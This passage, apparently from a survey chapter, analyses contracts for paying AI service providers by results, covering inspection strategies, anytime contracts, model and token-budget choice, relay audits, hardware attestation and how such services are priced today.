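If she knows the costs, she can work out how much to pay for a pass to make the large model worth using. The payment must be at least $8/0.2 = 40$ for the large model to beat the small one and $7/0.1 = 70$ for it to beat the medium one, so she pays 70. If she knows only that the large model costs at most 8 more than the cheapest, she has to pay $8/0.1 = 80$, because the medium model might cost as little as the small one.

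With more than two possible scores, she also has to decide which scores to pay for. Let TP be the chance that the best model gets paid, and FP the highest such chance for any cheaper model. (The letters stand for true and false positives, since the payment rule again works like a statistical test.) If she pays $B$ or nothing, the best model brings the provider at least $B(\text{TP} - \text{FP})$ more than any other, and this has to cover $b$. The payment and its average are therefore

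$$B = \frac{b}{\text{TP} - \text{FP}}, \qquad B \cdot \text{TP} = \frac{b}{1 - \text{FP}/\text{TP}}.$$

The min-budget contract uses the test with the largest difference between TP and FP, and the min-pay contract uses the one with the smallest ratio of FP to TP. Saig and colleagues prove that when the costs are unknown, no other contract does better on either measure, including contracts that pay different amounts for different scores. In the example, both contracts pay 80 cents for a pass, for an average payment of 48 cents for a program that costs 10 cents to produce.

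The provider gains nothing by using the large model for only some of the requests, because his profit from a mixture is an average of the profits he would make by using each model for all of them.

Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts for three sizes of the Llama 2 and CodeLlama models, using electricity use to estimate costs. On two sets of programming problems, not knowing the costs raised the payment by about 15 percent. The easier set required higher payments because the largest model outperformed the others by less. On a conversation benchmark where GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, the lowest average payment also rose by 15 percent, from 4.19 to 4.82 dollars per million tokens. The paper's figures for the smallest budget, 6.16 and 6.63 dollars, imply a rise of 7.6 percent, although the paper reports 1.7 percent. The contract with the smallest budget paid nothing for the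 lowest scores, a basic rate for the middle ones and extra for the highest.

These increases are modest, probably because the middle model costs little more to run than the smallest. If the medium model in the example cost 9 instead of 3, a client who knew that would pay 40, while one who didn't would still pay 80.

### Paying for a closer look

A test suite can check a program for almost nothing, but checking a medical summary may require paying a person to read it. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, the client sees a cheap first signal, such as the length of the answer, and then decides whether to buy a proper evaluation. Before the work starts, she commits to which signals will lead to an evaluation and what she will pay in each case.

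A linear program finds the best payments for a fixed set of inspections. Choosing the set is difficult, since 20 possible signals already give over a million sets. The paper gives efficient methods for when there are only a few models, or when the evaluation is independent of the first signal and the client wants the most expensive model. In the second case, an optimal contract pays for only one combination of signal and evaluation. In general, getting within any constant factor of the client's best payoff is NP-hard.

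One of the paper's tests uses 805 questions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The provider chooses between three OpenAI models, and an answer that beats GPT-4 Turbo's is worth 2 dollars to the client. Under the best contract, the client inspects only answers of up to 250 characters and pays 47 cents for each one the evaluator prefers to GPT-4 Turbo's. The client pays 3 cents for each longer answer without inspecting it. The client keeps 1 dollar per question on average, 14 percent more than under the best contract without selective inspection. Since the 2 dollars is an assumption, the exact percentage matters less than the finding that selective inspection can pay for itself.

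In a second experiment, on fixing software bugs, the client first runs two tests and can then pay for eight more. If tests are cheap, she should run the extra ones when the first two both pass. If they cost more, she should run them only when both fail, and if they are very expensive, she should not run them.

### Why random inspection can leave no best contract

A client might save money by inspecting only a random sample of answers. Suppose a good answer is worth 6 to her and costs the provider 1 to produce, while a poor one is worth nothing and costs him nothing. She can't tell them apart without an inspection that costs her 4. If she inspects every answer and pays 1 for a good one, she keeps $6 - 1 - 4 = 1$.

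Now let her inspect with probability $p$ and pay $1/p$ if she inspects and finds a good answer, and nothing otherwise. A good answer still earns the provider 1 on average, so he still has enough reason to produce it. She keeps

$$6 - 1 - 4p = 5 - 4p.$$

Inspecting one answer in ten and paying 10 leaves the principal 4.6. Inspecting one in a thousand and paying 1,000 leaves her 4.996. She can always do better by inspecting less often and paying more, but if she never inspects, the provider has no reason to do good work. So there is no best contract, and the game has no Stackelberg equilibrium. Mirrlees's penalties, which grow harsher and rarer without limit, fail to produce an optimal contract for the same reason.

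Contracts like these are impractical, so the paper considers two restrictions, either of which guarantees that a best contract exists.

The first is that an inspection can only lower the payment. If the client pays $s$ without an inspection, she can pay at most $s$ after one. This suits cases where inspections mostly find faults. In the example, a good answer must now earn $1/p$ whether or not she inspects it, so her total cost is $1/p + 4p$. This is lowest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 4. She then pays 2 for the answer unless an inspection shows it is poor, and her gain after all costs is 2. This gain is less than the 5 she could approach before, but twice what she gets by always inspecting.

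Under the second restriction, she can commit to the payments but not to how often she inspects, so she inspects only if doing so costs her no more than not inspecting. To be willing to inspect a good answer at random, she has to pay exactly 4 less after an inspection than without one. A good answer must still earn at least $1/p$ when inspected, so she would spend $4 + 1/p$ in total. Her best option is to inspect every time and keep 1, as before. She makes this credible by promising at least 5 for any answer she doesn't inspect, which she never has to pay because she inspects them all.

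Random inspection does not benefit the principal in this case. But the paper proves that it never does worse than a fixed inspection rule under either restriction, and gives examples under each restriction where it does better.

### Clients who may leave at any time

The contracts discussed so far cover work of a fixed length, but clients can usually cancel a subscription or stop sending requests at any time. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show that this can make an otherwise effective contract fail.

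Suppose a good model costs the provider 3 per attempt and succeeds 60 percent of the time, while a cheap one costs 1 and succeeds 50 percent of the time. The most obvious contract pays a fixed sum for each success. But a client who needs only one solution, such as a proof of a theorem, will leave after the first success, so the provider gets paid once whichever model he uses. The good model needs $1/0.6$ attempts on average, which cost $3/0.6 = 5$, while the cheap one costs $1/0.5 = 2$ on average. He therefore uses the cheap model, and a higher payment doesn't change this, because he receives it with either model.

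The same thing happens whenever the ratio of costs is larger than the ratio of success rates. On a leaderboard for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61 percent of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50 percent, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much.

The client could also pay one large sum at the end if every task succeeded. For a fixed number of tasks, this has the lowest expected payment, since a perfect record is the strongest evidence that the provider used the good model. But if the client leaves after the first failure, the record always contains a failure, so she never pays. The provider then loses 7.5 on average with the good model and 2 with the cheap one, so he again prefers the cheap one.

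Velasevic and colleagues instead base the payment on the likelihood ratio of the whole record. In the example, each success multiplies the ratio by $0.5/0.6 = 5/6$ and each failure multiplies it by $0.5/0.4 = 5/4$. After $a$ successes and $f$ failures it is

$$M = \left(\tfrac56\right)^a \left(\tfrac54\right)^f.$$

The client pays a fixed sum $B$ if $M$ is at most 1 when she leaves, which means the record is at least as likely with the good model as with the cheap one. Otherwise she pays nothing. Here, she pays if at least about 55 percent of the tasks succeeded.

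As with any outcome, a payment for a record encourages good work only if good work makes the record more likely. Why the client left makes no difference to that, so the same records are worth paying for under every exit rule, and only the size of the payment has to change. It must be at least

$$B = \max_{\text{exit rules}} \; \frac{\text{extra cost of the good model}}{\text{total variation distance between the records}},$$

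which is the formula for two training-set sizes from the previous section, applied to the worst exit rule.

If the client leaves after three tasks at the latest, the calculation is short:

| The client leaves | Extra cost | Difference in chance of payment | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| after one task | 2 | 0.10 | 20 |
| after the first success | 2.93 | 0.10 | 29.3 |
| after the first failure | 4.13 | 0.11 | 37.5 |
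| after three tasks | 6 | 0.148 | 40.5 |
| after two tasks if one succeeded and one failed, otherwise after three | 5.06 | 0.11 | 46 |

The last rule is the worst possible one, so a payment of 46 makes the good model the better choice no matter when she leaves. This is 13 percent more than she would need if both sides knew she would stay for three tasks. Under the worst rule, she leaves when the record gives almost no evidence about the model, with $M$ at 1.04. Velasevic and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations. They give an efficient algorithm that finds the payment by working backwards from the last task.

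The contract is expensive. A client who stays for three tasks pays 29.8 on average for work that costs the provider 9. She can expect 1.8 successes, compared with 1.5 from the cheap model, which would cost only 3 to run. Three tasks are too few to distinguish a success rate of 60 percent from one of 50. A step in the contract can also be a month's work, and a hundred tasks a month would provide much better evidence, but the client could then leave only at the end of a month.

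The rule can also penalize an honest provider, who goes unpaid 35 percent of the time even if he uses the good model for three tasks. The client can be more lenient and pay as long as $M$ is at most $1/\alpha$. The chance that an honest provider goes unpaid is then at most $\alpha$ under any exit rule, but she usually has to pay more. If the cutoff is too high, the provider has no incentive to use the good model. With a cutoff of 2, for example, she would pay even after a single failure, so a provider who expected her to leave after one task would use the cheap model.

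To calculate $M$, the client needs to know how often the cheap model succeeds. If she doesn't, she can keep a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied after each task by

$$1 + \lambda\,(s_0 - s),$$

where $s$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $s_0$ is the success rate the provider promised, and $\lambda$ is a number she chooses. With $s_0 = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 5/12$, the two multipliers are again $5/6$ and $5/4$. Other values of $\lambda$ give the honest provider the same protection but require a larger payment. In the tests with the leaderboard data, a value near the right one cost only a little more.

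Velasevic and colleagues also designed a contract to make a provider choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 3.7 Sonnet, and found that it deterred the provider from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard. But in general, a contract can rule out one cheap model and still leave a worse and more expensive one attractive. The leaderboard has only 50 tasks, so the true gap between two models could be quite different from the measured one, and the payment is very sensitive to that gap.

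### Choosing the tool as well as the effort

The agent in Sreenivas and Larson's model, who chooses both a language model and a token budget, gets a share $\alpha$ of the value of the result. Each model's accuracy after $x$ tokens is

$$q(x) = A\,(1 - e^{-kx}),$$

where $A$ is the highest accuracy the model can reach and $k$ measures how quickly it gets there. If a token costs $c$, the agent stops when one more token would cost him as much as it adds to his share. The accuracy is then

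$$A\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right), \quad \text{with } \tau = \frac{c}{Ak},$$

so he does nothing at all unless his share is above $\tau$. With only one model available, the principal keeps $(1-\alpha)$ times this accuracy, which is largest at $\alpha = \sqrt{\tau}$.

With two models, she may have to offer more to get the agent to switch to the better one. Sreenivas and Larson measured $A$ and $k$ for several small models, along with the number of tokens each one uses before it gets any question right. For mathematics problems, they paired two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and assumed that the larger one costs four times as much per token. With only the larger model available, the best share would be about 23 percent. But below 36.7 percent the agent prefers the smaller model, so this is the share she should offer. Their formulas give the following results at that share:

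| Model | Tokens per question | Agent's cost | Accuracy | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 695 | 3.5 | 47% | 30 |
| Larger | 592 | 11.8 | 70% | 45 |

After switching models, the agent uses fewer tokens but spends more than three times as much and gets far more questions right. The number of tokens is therefore a poor measure of effort when the agent can change models.

A higher share of the reward doesn't always lead the agent to choose the more accurate model. When Sreenivas and Larson paired the smaller Llama model with a DeepSeek model that can reach 75 percent accuracy instead of 50, the agent never switched to the DeepSeek model, which uses almost a thousand tokens before it gets anything right. Even an agent who receives the whole reward prefers the Llama model, because the extra accuracy is worth less than it costs.

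### Contracts, audits and attestation

All four designs assume that the client, as principal, sets the terms. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that providers of language models set their prices unilaterally, and Velasevic and colleagues list the client's bargaining power among their assumptions. A hospital group that buys a great deal might be able to negotiate such a contract, but someone with a 20-dollar subscription can't. A provider could also offer one to convince clients that it will use the good model, as in the agent-designed contracts discussed earlier. This seems more likely where clients have reason to doubt the provider and can turn to competitors.

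The evaluation is another weak point. The client can make up for noise by paying more, but as the examples show, the extra payment can be several times the cost of the work. A provider can also tailor his output to the evaluator instead of the client's needs. Under the AlpacaEval contract, he could lengthen his weak answers past 250 characters and collect 3 cents for each without an inspection. If another language model does the scoring, he can learn which answers it scores highly. The earlier example of a classifier trained to suit the client's test shows the same problem.

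Checking which model is answering may be far cheaper than paying for results. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly send a service simple requests, such as picking a random number from a list, and compare its answers with those of the official service. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so 250 requests, which together cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, are usually enough to detect a complete substitution. By comparison, in the example with three models, the large model's provider earned 38 cents above cost on a single program.

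But the audit needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, so it doesn't help against a company that is the only source of its own model. It also can't distinguish a different model from the same model with different settings, and a reseller who recognizes the test questions can send them to the real model. Paying by results is harder to evade in this way because the client can judge the provider's ordinary work instead of using test questions. Under payment by results, it also doesn't matter which model the provider used, because the client loses nothing if a cheaper one does the job equally well.

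The strongest check is attestation, in which secure hardware certifies which software and model it ran. Cai and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model and found that the hardware processed about 3 percent fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15 percent fewer with a single request. The slowdown is small given that the client gets near certainty about the model, but the provider has to install the system and the client has to trust the hardware's maker. For a client who wants a named model, attestation looks better than a contract wherever a provider offers it. It is less useful to a client who hands over a whole job and wants the agent to pick the right model, because it gives the agent no reason to choose well.

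### How clients pay in practice

AI companies still usually charge a subscription or a price per token, and Dütting and colleagues give OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Smaller companies that sell AI agents have also charged for use. Sun and colleagues listed the prices of four such companies in 2025, and none depended on whether the agent succeeded. Manus charged 19 dollars a month for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks, and Firecrawl's research service charged one credit for each web page it analysed.

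The contracts in this section have been tested only on benchmark data and in simulations. A provider actually paid under one might respond in ways these tests don't show, for instance by refusing difficult requests that he is unlikely to be paid for.
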